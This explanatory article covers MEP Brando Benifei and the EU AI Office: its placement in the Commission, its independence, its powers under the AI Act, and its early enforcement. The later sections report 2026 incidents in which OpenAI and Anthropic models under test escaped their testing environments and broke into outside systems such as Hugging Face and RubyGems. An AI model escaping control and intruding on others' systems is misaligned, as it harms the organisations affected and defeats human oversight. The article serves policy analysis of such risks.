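# Brando Benifei on the EU AI Office's powers, resources and independence

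## Who is Brando Benifei, and what is the EU AI Office?

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of the two people who led its work on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, under that law. Benifei has argued since 2022 that Europe needs a strong supervisor for such models at EU level. He now presses the Commission to support the AI Office, staff it and let it act.

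He is in his third term and sits with the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats, the main centre-left group. According to the International Institute of Communications' profile *Brando Benifei MEP*, he won re-election in 2024 with around 65,000 preference votes, a few months after *The Parliament Magazine* gave him an award for his work on the AI Act. He also chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States. The delegation has no say over the AI Act, but it puts him in contact with politicians in the country where most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, he said in a statement as chair, published by the European Parliament, that Europe was ready to relaunch dialogue with the new Congress. He was firmer on regulation in the European Center for Populism Studies' *MEP Benifei* (2026), where he said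 "Regulations are decided in Europe, by Europeans, for Europeans" and called this "an absolute red line".

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission proposes a law like the AI Act and sends it to Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Parliament and the Council each settle their own position. Their negotiators then meet, with the Commission present, to agree on a text, which becomes law only if both institutions approve it.

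In Parliament, a committee gives the proposal to a rapporteur, a member who drafts the amendments, finds a majority for them and then speaks for Parliament in the talks with the governments. Two committees shared the AI Act, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties, so it had two co-rapporteurs, Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. They had a great deal of influence over the wording but could not impose it, since the governments also had to accept the result.

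The AI omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in 2026, went through the same steps more quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The two committees adopted their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The Council gave final approval that June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

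### What the AI Act covers

The Act regulates both AI systems and AI models, and the difference largely determines who enforces the rules. A system is the finished product someone uses, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A model is the trained component inside it. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for Parliament's research service, that general-purpose AI models are those that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. His examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3.

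Every provider of such a model, meaning the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market, must document certain information and give it to the authorities or to the businesses that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of some general-purpose models have extra duties because their models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which is large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. Marcelin writes that a model enters this class if it reaches a level of capability defined in the law or if the Commission designates it. Its provider then has to evaluate the model and assess its risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the harms include chemical, biological, radiological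 and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control. "Loss of control" covers AI that acts outside human control, so the category extends well beyond misuse by criminals.

The AI Act regulates systems according to how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The Act allows systems for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets credit, but attaches requirements to them. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency rules, which require that people be told when they are dealing with a machine or looking at generated content. Most other systems face few obligations or none.

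### Who enforces it

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which can inspect providers' documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

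There are exceptions. When one company provides both a model and the system built on it, the Office supervises both. It also supervises AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. The omnibus added these responsibilities, moving more of the work to Brussels. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, supervises AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

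When OpenAI runs a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on that same model, the Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the tool. A fault in the tool could therefore involve two regulators, one of which has no authority over the part the other inspects.

Member states were slow to set up their half of this arrangement. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. Benifei cited the same figure at a meeting with national parliamentarians in April 2026, described in *Échange interparlementaire*, a report by the Belgian member of parliament Keuten (2026) for his own chamber. Benifei told them that leaving governance to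 the member states was a political choice with risks, and pointed to the EU's data protection law, where uneven resources and fragmented supervision had caused trouble. Germany and Lithuania had chosen a single authority, Spain and Ireland were dividing the job among several, and Austria and Croatia had named nobody.

The AI Office does other work besides enforcement. The Commission created it inside DG CNECT, its department for digital policy, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives it a long list of tasks. Its staff develop methods for testing models, investigate possible infringements, help to draw up codes of practice and run the secretariat of the board on which the member states sit. They also have to support the roll-out of AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. The Commission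 lists six units, of which one is for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. The other four deal with matters such as robotics, innovation and health. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. This range of work matters to the later discussion of how many people the Office employs.

### The timeline

| Date | What happened, or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
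| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with a plan for an independent AI Office |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement |
| 24 January 2024 | The Commission creates the AI Office within DG CNECT |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for providers of general-purpose models |
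| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems start, after a delay under the omnibus |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The Commission set up the Office before the final votes on the AI Act because it wanted preparations to begin at once. Model providers had legal obligations from August 2025, but the Office could not yet penalise anyone for ignoring them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, commission independent evaluations and seek fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* sets out.

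About three weeks after the powers began, the Commission sent several developers requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, described the requests to Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) and said that press reports named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the recipients. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

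### What Benifei can do about it

Benifei's formal job as rapporteur ended when the Act passed. He now co-chairs a working group that Parliament decided to set up in July 2024 to monitor how the Act is carried out. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law’s implementation*, reported that Parliament already had similar groups for two other digital laws, partly to keep political pressure on the Commission. In October 2024, Parliament chose Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, to lead the new group. McNamara had entered Parliament only that summer, as Kroet (2024) noted in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, so of the two, only Benifei was there for the negotiations. The group meets every month, mostly in private.

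A co-chair mainly has access to the people who run the Office, whom he can call in and question. At the first meeting, on 24 October 2024, members asked the Office for the list of participants in the Code of Practice, the voluntary code that model providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. They also asked to give the drafters their views on the first version. Benifei told Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days*, that missteps at this stage might be "disastrous". In February 2026 the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, came to present the omnibus and discuss it with members, according to the European Parliament.

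Because the meetings are closed, the public part of the job matters more. The co-chairs report back to committee in sessions that anyone can watch. Benifei did so in January 2025, in a session covered by Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. Any member can also put questions to the Commission, which has to answer them and sometimes discloses facts it had not volunteered. A question from another member led to the figures in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

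In 2025 Benifei and Axel Voss, a German conservative, also wrote to two commissioners and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to revive a draft law on liability for harm that AI causes. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* gives the details. Benifei was still calling for new liability rules in his October 2026 interview with Jahangir, which suggests that such letters have limited influence.

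Parliament has more influence through the EU's annual budget, which it decides together with the Council. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, told the working group that Parliament's help in the budget procedure had allowed him to recruit new staff for his AI Act unit. It is harder for Parliament to help the AI Office this way, because the Supervisor's institution has its own budget, while the Office depends on how the Commission distributes staff within DG CNECT.

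None of this lets Benifei tell the Office what to do. Its staff work under DG CNECT's management plan and the Commission's internal procedures, and when they investigate a company, they help prepare a decision that the Commission then takes. He cannot open a case, choose its target or set a fine. Parliament can dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is far too drastic for a dispute over one office.

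### What he wants

Benifei wants a strong, expert supervisor at EU level that uses the powers it has. According to Keuten, he said at the April 2026 meeting that lawmakers had given the AI Office so much responsibility precisely to avoid fragmented enforcement, and he welcomed the prospect that the omnibus would strengthen it further. He also said Europe struggles to attract and keep experts because private companies can offer much better terms. He thinks public bodies should be able to hire the best people in every field, not just those with a strong sense of duty or a passion for AI ethics.

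Benifei presents safety and business as compatible. In a 2024 interview with Publyon, a consultancy, he said the Act aimed to build trust so that more people and firms would take up AI. Two years later he gave the same reason for wanting a capable Office, saying its experts should help companies as well as deal with real risks, which would increase public confidence in AI. He has treated the will to act as something Parliament must keep demanding. When the working group first met the Office, he told Bertuzzi that members would keep up the pressure so that the Commission did not scale down its ambition.

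## Why is the AI Office part of the Commission and not an independent body?

In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act without an AI Office. National authorities would enforce the law in their own countries, and an advisory European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate them. The heads of those authorities would sit on the Board with the European Data Protection Supervisor. Under the original wording, which EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, prints beside Parliament's later amendments, the Commission would chair the Board, call its meetings and prepare the agenda. The Board would also need the Commission's consent to adopt its own rules of procedure.

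The 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models either, then mostly called "foundation models", according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. ChatGPT came out a year and a half later, so nobody yet had to decide who should supervise its developer.

### The November 2022 draft

Benifei and Tudorache wanted something much more centralised, and in November 2022 they circulated a draft that replaced the Board with an AI Office. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, a summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes a body just short of a full EU agency. It would have had its own staff, funding and legal personality, so it could act in its own name and not as a branch of another institution. It would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and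 the Council.

This first version of the Office would also have had the power to settle serious disagreements between national authorities about which of them should handle a case, by issuing a binding decision within three months. The EU's experience with data protection suggests that such a power matters. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles their cases, and its rulings have been contentious. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) calls the European Data Protection Board's power to overrule national regulators a critical mechanism for dealing with such rulings.

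Conservative members of Parliament had already resisted the idea of an AI agency on budget grounds, according to Competition Policy International. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, acknowledged the budget worries but still supported the plan. It argued that AI was advancing too quickly, and was too hard to understand, for the EU to do without a central body of experts. The association also hoped that this body would help small firms find funding.

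In February 2023, before Parliament began negotiating with the governments, the co-rapporteurs circulated a new draft that "significantly downsized" Parliament's own proposed Office, as Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *MEPs extend ban on social scoring, reduce AI Office role*. He thought concern about resources might explain the change.

### What Parliament voted for in June 2023

The text that Parliament adopted kept the AI Office independent but removed most of its powers. Under the amended Article 56, published on EUR-Lex, the office would be "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, a seat in Brussels and adequate money and staff. A management board would set its strategy, adopt its budget and appoint its executive director, with one vote for each member state's supervisory authority. In an almost exact reversal of the 2021 design, the Commission would have a seat on the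 board but no vote, and it could not chair the board because the chair had to be a voting member.

Parliament also wanted the director to "neither seek nor take instructions from any government or from any other body". Parliament and the Council would be able to call the director to hearings and ask for a report on his or her performance.

The Office would mostly have advised, coordinated and monitored. It would have issued opinions, helped national authorities build expertise and published an annual report. It would also have mediated disputes, whereas the 2022 draft would have let it settle them. For foundation models, it would have held regular talks with developers about compliance, issued guidelines on what counts as a large training run, and kept a record of known large training runs.

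But the Office could not have investigated a developer on its own authority. If a foundation model or a high-risk system appeared to break the law on a large scale, for example by affecting at least 45 million people in more than one member state, national authorities could have opened a joint investigation. The Office would have coordinated it, but the national authorities would have kept the powers to investigate and to fine. Fines for a foundation model could have reached €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The authorities would have reported their fines to the Office once a year.

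The amendments contain one odd exception, for AI systems that comply with the law but are still dangerous. When a national authority acts against such a system, one amendment has the AI Office decide whether the authority was right to act, but the next has the Commission announce "its decision" on the same matter. Bertuzzi noticed in February that the draft gave the Commission the final decision on systems that broke the rules and the Office the final decision on dangerous systems that followed them. He attributed the inconsistency to political bargaining, and nobody seems to have fixed it before the vote.

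The body Parliament proposed in June 2023 was a modest start, and Parliament evidently expected to return to the question of enforcement. Two years after the Act began to apply, the Commission would have had to assess whether the Office had enough power and whether to upgrade its "enforcement competences". After five years, it would have had to consider whether the EU needed a full agency.

### How the Office ended up in DG CNECT

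By November 2023 the plan had changed again. *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), a brief from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a compromise with both an AI Office and an AI Board. The Office would oversee enforcement, although member states would carry out its tasks, and the Board would ensure that member states applied the law consistently. In January 2024, less than seven weeks after the political agreement on the Act, the Commission set up the Office inside DG CNECT by its own decision.

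That decision ties the Office to DG CNECT's management plan and gives it little staff or money of its own. DG CNECT staffed it with officials who already worked on AI or whom it moved from other work, and its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund. In a footnote, the European Commission adds that the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules, so its name gives it no special status.

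The lawmakers then wrote the Act to fit the Office that the Commission had already set up. *Governance at Union Level* (2024), a copy of the article that national governments endorsed in early February, records that the Commission "has established the European AI Office by Decision". In the final Act, a reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission also noted in January that it might revise its decision once the Act had passed. It can therefore reorganise the Office without a vote in Parliament, which it could not have done with the body that Parliament designed.

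Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, gave the clearest public reason for placing the AI Office within the Commission. He told an industry conference in February 2024 that the Commission had put itself forward to house the Office because of the overlap with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Greenacre (2024), in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*, quotes him as saying that the teams enforcing those laws had "plenty of experts in algorithms". DG CNECT also runs the EU's supercomputing work. Viola defended the Office's role in both supervising and promoting AI by citing a need "to always look at the two sides of the coin".

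The argument about shared expertise is good, because a chatbot inside a large search engine can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and it would be wasteful for two bodies to study the same product. But the argument does not explain why the enforcers had to be part of the Commission's policy department, since separate bodies can also exchange staff and information.

It is less clear whether cost was a reason. The conservative members of Parliament are the ones on record as raising it, and the Commission does not mention it in the January decision, although redeploying existing staff was presumably cheaper than founding an agency. Time probably mattered too. Tudorache told Agence Europe in May 2023 that the Office would need one to two years of preparation. Novelli and colleagues consider the time it takes to found a new authority a serious drawback for member states,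 given the Act's deadlines, and that applies at least as much to a new EU agency.

France was content with the result. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*, the French finance ministry pointed out that the Office was "a service and not an agency" and said that France meant to be closely involved in its work, wherever it was located. France also offered to host part of the Office.

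None of these accounts gives Benifei's reasons for accepting the change. His more recent remark about Europeans deciding Europe's regulations does not explain it either, because it concerns pressure from outside the EU, not the Office's place in the Commission.

### Would Parliament's body have been weaker?

On paper it would have been more independent and much weaker.

| | Parliament's plan, June 2023 | The AI Office since January 2024 |
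|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Separate EU body | Part of DG CNECT |
| Who directs it | A board on which only national authorities vote | The Commission, through DG CNECT's management plan |
| Who investigates model developers | National authorities, with the Office coordinating | The Office |
| Who fines them | National authorities | The Commission, with the Office preparing the decision |
| Who can reorganise it | Parliament and the Council, by changing the law | The Commission |

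Under Parliament's plan, a case against OpenAI would have started with one or more national authorities. Member states have been slow even to name those authorities, so such a case might well have stalled. Today the AI Office can demand the documents, and the Commission, which it is part of, can impose the fine. For anyone who mainly wants a regulator that can act against the largest developers, the current arrangement is better.

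The EU may not have had to choose between a strong Office and an independent one. The Office has strong powers because lawmakers gave them to the Commission, which the Office is part of. They could in principle have given some of those powers to a separate body. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, supervises credit rating agencies directly and can fine them. Parliament's review clause pointed towards an independent Office first and stronger enforcement powers later.

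Novelli and colleagues compare three ways to organise the work at EU level: keep it inside the Commission, give it to an agency, or split it between a Commission department and one or more agencies. They favour the split as the most robust. They also think the Office may need more autonomy, perhaps by being detached from the Commission's administration, if the EU adds further AI laws to its workload.

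### Independence from whom?

People who call for an "independent" AI Office can mean at least three things, and the Office does worse on some of them than on others.

The AI Office has no legal personality, so a company that wants to challenge a fine will have to bring its case against the Commission.

The Office is poorly protected from the Commission's political priorities. DG CNECT steers the Office's priorities and resources, and the Office has to promote AI as well as supervise it. Parliament's version also listed the uptake of AI among the Office's purposes, but a board of national regulators would have decided how to balance uptake against supervision. Those regulators were supposed to take no instructions.

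For example, the Office's director presented the omnibus to Parliament, which is normal for a Commission official. The head of an independent regulator could have told members whether the changes were a good idea.

The Office's independence from AI companies depends much less on whether it is part of the Commission. Any supervisor of AI models has to talk to the few firms that build them, and Parliament wanted the Office it proposed to discuss "industry best practices for self-governance" with them. As safeguards, Parliament's proposal barred board members from having conflicting commercial interests, allowed national authorities to attend the meetings with developers, and required an advisory forum to balance commercial and non-commercial members. The Commission's decision requires the Office to work with AI developers, scientists and civil society, but contains no comparable rule about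 balance. Novelli and colleagues worry that outsiders cannot easily see how the Office forms its advice to the Commission, a problem that matters more when the Office consults so many interested parties.

### The Code of Practice as a test

Drafting the Code of Practice strained the AI Office's political and commercial independence. The code is voluntary, but it turns the Act's fairly general duties into specific steps, so whoever writes it has considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

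Benifei's first worry was that the companies would write the code of practice themselves. In July 2024, three weeks before the Act entered into force, he and other members of Parliament signed a letter warning that the Commission's plan to begin with the model providers alone could let them "define concrete practices on their own terms", according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They asked for a process that included civil society, academics and a wider range of businesses. They also argued that a code written by the dominant firms would carry less weight in the rest of the world.

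The Commission did open up the drafting by appointing independent experts as chairs and letting outside organisations take part. By its own count, more than 1,000 participants contributed. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced this, but the result was much closer to what the members had asked for than to the plan they had criticised.

Parliament was still outside the process. At the October 2024 meeting that Bertuzzi reported on, the working group had to ask the Office who was taking part. Benifei, who had helped write the law, was asking for a chance to comment on the document that would interpret it.

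The dispute came back at the end of the drafting, in July 2025, when members of Parliament alleged in a letter that the drafters had made late removals from the code that Parliament had not seen. This complaint was different from the one a year earlier. A great many people had by then taken part in the drafting, but wide participation in the early rounds is little protection if the important changes come in the last one. Benifei nevertheless welcomed the final code. A person can object to how the last changes were made and still prefer this code to having none.

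The Commission answers such criticism by saying that independent experts drafted the code and that everyone with an interest had a chance to contribute. Some companies thought the code was too strict. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the other leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the whole code.

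Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not simply dictate the text. Companies may still have won concessions in the final weeks, which was the concern of the July 2025 letter. An outsider would need to compare the last drafts and know who asked for each change to judge whether they did.

An independent Office might not have handled this better. Parliament wanted the EU's law on public access to documents to apply to the Office it proposed, but that law already applies to the Commission. Parliament's 2023 text also had no direct equivalent of the Code of Practice. The closest it came was voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that were not high-risk, which it would have let providers write themselves.

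## Does Benifei think the AI Office has enough legal power?

Benifei thinks the AI Office has enough legal power, at least to supervise AI models. In September he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Office could already get access to models, run independent evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. He thought it needed political support, money and experts from the Commission, rather than more powers, so that it could "act immediately". He does want a new law on compensation for victims, but that law would not add to the Office's powers.

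### The powers, step by step

The Act gives these powers to the Commission, which uses them through the AI Office.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider | When it needs them to check whether the provider complies |
| 92 | Get access to a model and evaluate it | When the information is insufficient, or when the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
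| 93 | Require a provider to meet its obligations | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| 93 | Require measures to reduce a risk | After an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider | When the provider, on purpose or through negligence, has broken the rules or defied one of the steps above |

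A request for information is the easiest step, because the Commission does not have to suspect a company of anything. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and specify the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

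An evaluation is more intrusive. The Office can appoint experts from the panel to test the model, as Lawfare explains. It can ask for access through an API, the interface outside software uses to send queries to a model, or through other means, including the source code. The Commission has adopted a regulation, published on EUR-Lex, that sets detailed arrangements for these evaluations and time limits for imposing fines.

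According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can require mitigation only if an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the text sets no such condition for recalling a model, which is much harsher. But a company would presumably go to court over a recall that no evaluation supported, so the Commission has good reason to evaluate first. Benifei's "immediately" is therefore a little optimistic, because the Office can send a request at once but the steps that would make a model safer take longer.

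If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding and close the case early. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle without a finding that they broke the rules.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. According to Lawfare, 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lawfare also describes a maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the 3% or €15 million maximum for every kind of breach. Before it fines a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or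 increase the fine.

Some models are not yet within reach of the Office's powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. It adds that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" (talks with a company about how it complies) and may use its formal powers if those fail.

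Everything on Benifei's list is in the Act. The doubts are about which models the list applies to.

### Does the law reach a model still in testing?

The Commission also says the law is sufficient, but it treats the existing powers as a reason not to add safeguards, while Benifei treats them as a reason to support the Office that has to use them. In September 2026, journalists asked the Commission about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up. A spokesperson answered that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reported.

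The summer's incidents are a good test of both positions. While OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models, some of them reached the internet and entered the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Google disclosed something similar in September. Such incidents are difficult for a regulator because a company may be testing a model it has not released and may never release.

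A recall cannot work against an unreleased model, because the model is not on the market. Benifei's statement is consistent with this, since he spoke of recalling models "placed on the EU market". It is less clear whether the Commission can evaluate an unreleased model or require its developer to take precautions.

Gianmarco Gori, a postdoctoral researcher in law and technology at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on this. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market or puts it into service. A model that escapes from a test can affect the real world before then. The Act also exempts research activities, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

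The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, a provider can break the law through a careless test long before release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter had similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

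This reading works best for models that a company eventually releases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites legal authors who think the duties already apply while a company is developing a model for release in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce them until the launch. That view still does not cover models that the company doesn't plan to release.

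OpenAI's case involved both an internal model and a released one. The company says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was "not intended for public release". The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released on 9 July 2026, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brings the incident under the Act's reporting duty, and that the report must then cover the internal model too. The Commission therefore has a reasonable basis for examining the case, though it would have a much weaker one if the internal model had acted alone.

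Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that a company could say it had fixed the problem, or had shut down the model and moved to another. He would rather know which powers can prevent the next incident. He suggests checking whether companies keep their promises in the Code of Practice. Regulators could also spell out what mitigation they may require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem.

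Pandit's suggestions would not obviously need a new law, which fits Benifei's view. Gori's doubt is more serious for Benifei, because political backing cannot give the Office a power that the Act does not grant. The Commission's reading of the Act is plausible, but no court has ruled on it. If the courts read the Act narrowly, lawmakers would have to amend it before the Office could supervise purely internal models. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers were already calling by October for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

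### The incident that OpenAI did not report

In May 2026, before the better-known cases, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package registry. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that this failure breached the Act's reporting requirement.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear what counts as one. LawAI points out that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and never adapted it to models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that damages nothing physical may not fit any of these, since "property" appears to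 mean physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches to fill the gap, but neither binds a court.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the earlier one, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the omission. LawAI wants the Office to state in its guidelines that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, which would not require a new law. LawAI also wants companies to report incidents that involve only internal models if the effects in the EU are substantial, but it is unsure whether the current Act can be interpreted to require this.

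All this counts against the claim that everything is in place, because the power to demand documents is of little use if the Office does not know that anything has happened. It counts less against Benifei, who told Soares that he wanted clearer rules, proper enforcement and fines large enough to deter "corporate irresponsibility". He prefers these measures to a ban on research.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

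The Commission's late-August requests for information went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission asked how the companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Separately, it pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

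The incidents led to further requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and made formal demands, Constantin wrote in October. The Commission asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

News reports that month called this an investigation. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. Four months after the enforcement powers began, the Commission had not publicly announced any model evaluations, required measures or fines.

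Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, the German conservative who worked with Benifei on liability, had become very critical of how the Commission was keeping up with AI. According to Uuk, Voss thinks enforcement falls short, including against companies that do too little to avoid losing control of their models. Uuk has written that the requests are "a necessary first step" but not enough on their own.

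Four months is fairly normal by the Commission's own standards. The Digital Services Act's duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, according to Lawfare. None of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. But Voss has a point, because AI developers replace their models quickly, and a case that moves at the same speed could end after the company has retired the model.

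### Where Benifei does want a new law

Benifei's main argument for liability rules is that a fine punishes the company but does not compensate anyone it has harmed. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises this argument from his October interview. Suppose a model under test breaks into a firm's systems and the Commission fines the developer. The firm may still have to sue to recover its losses, and to win it may have to prove that the developer was at fault and that this fault caused the damage. Benifei says both are difficult to prove, particularly when an AI system makes its own decisions.

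The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, and Benifei followed it for his political group as a "shadow rapporteur". He considered the Commission's February 2025 announcement that it would withdraw the proposal a setback for Europe's strategic influence on AI governance, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In a letter that spring, he and Voss warned of legal fragmentation and weaker protection for people harmed by AI, as MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025) reported. They wanted the Commission to include an updated version in its next digital simplification package, Agence Europe wrote.

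They also lost in Parliament, where the internal market committee rejected the proposed directive by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. EESC's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* timeline dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October. That December, the Legal Affairs Committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

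A study that Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither the old directive nor the EU's revised Product Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The study recommended strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove fault. That would remove one of the two difficulties Benifei describes, but the victim would still have to show what caused the harm.

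The summer's incidents revived the dispute. Soares reported that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been reluctant. Síkela added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Socialists and Greens called for a new law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover the testing and development of AI.

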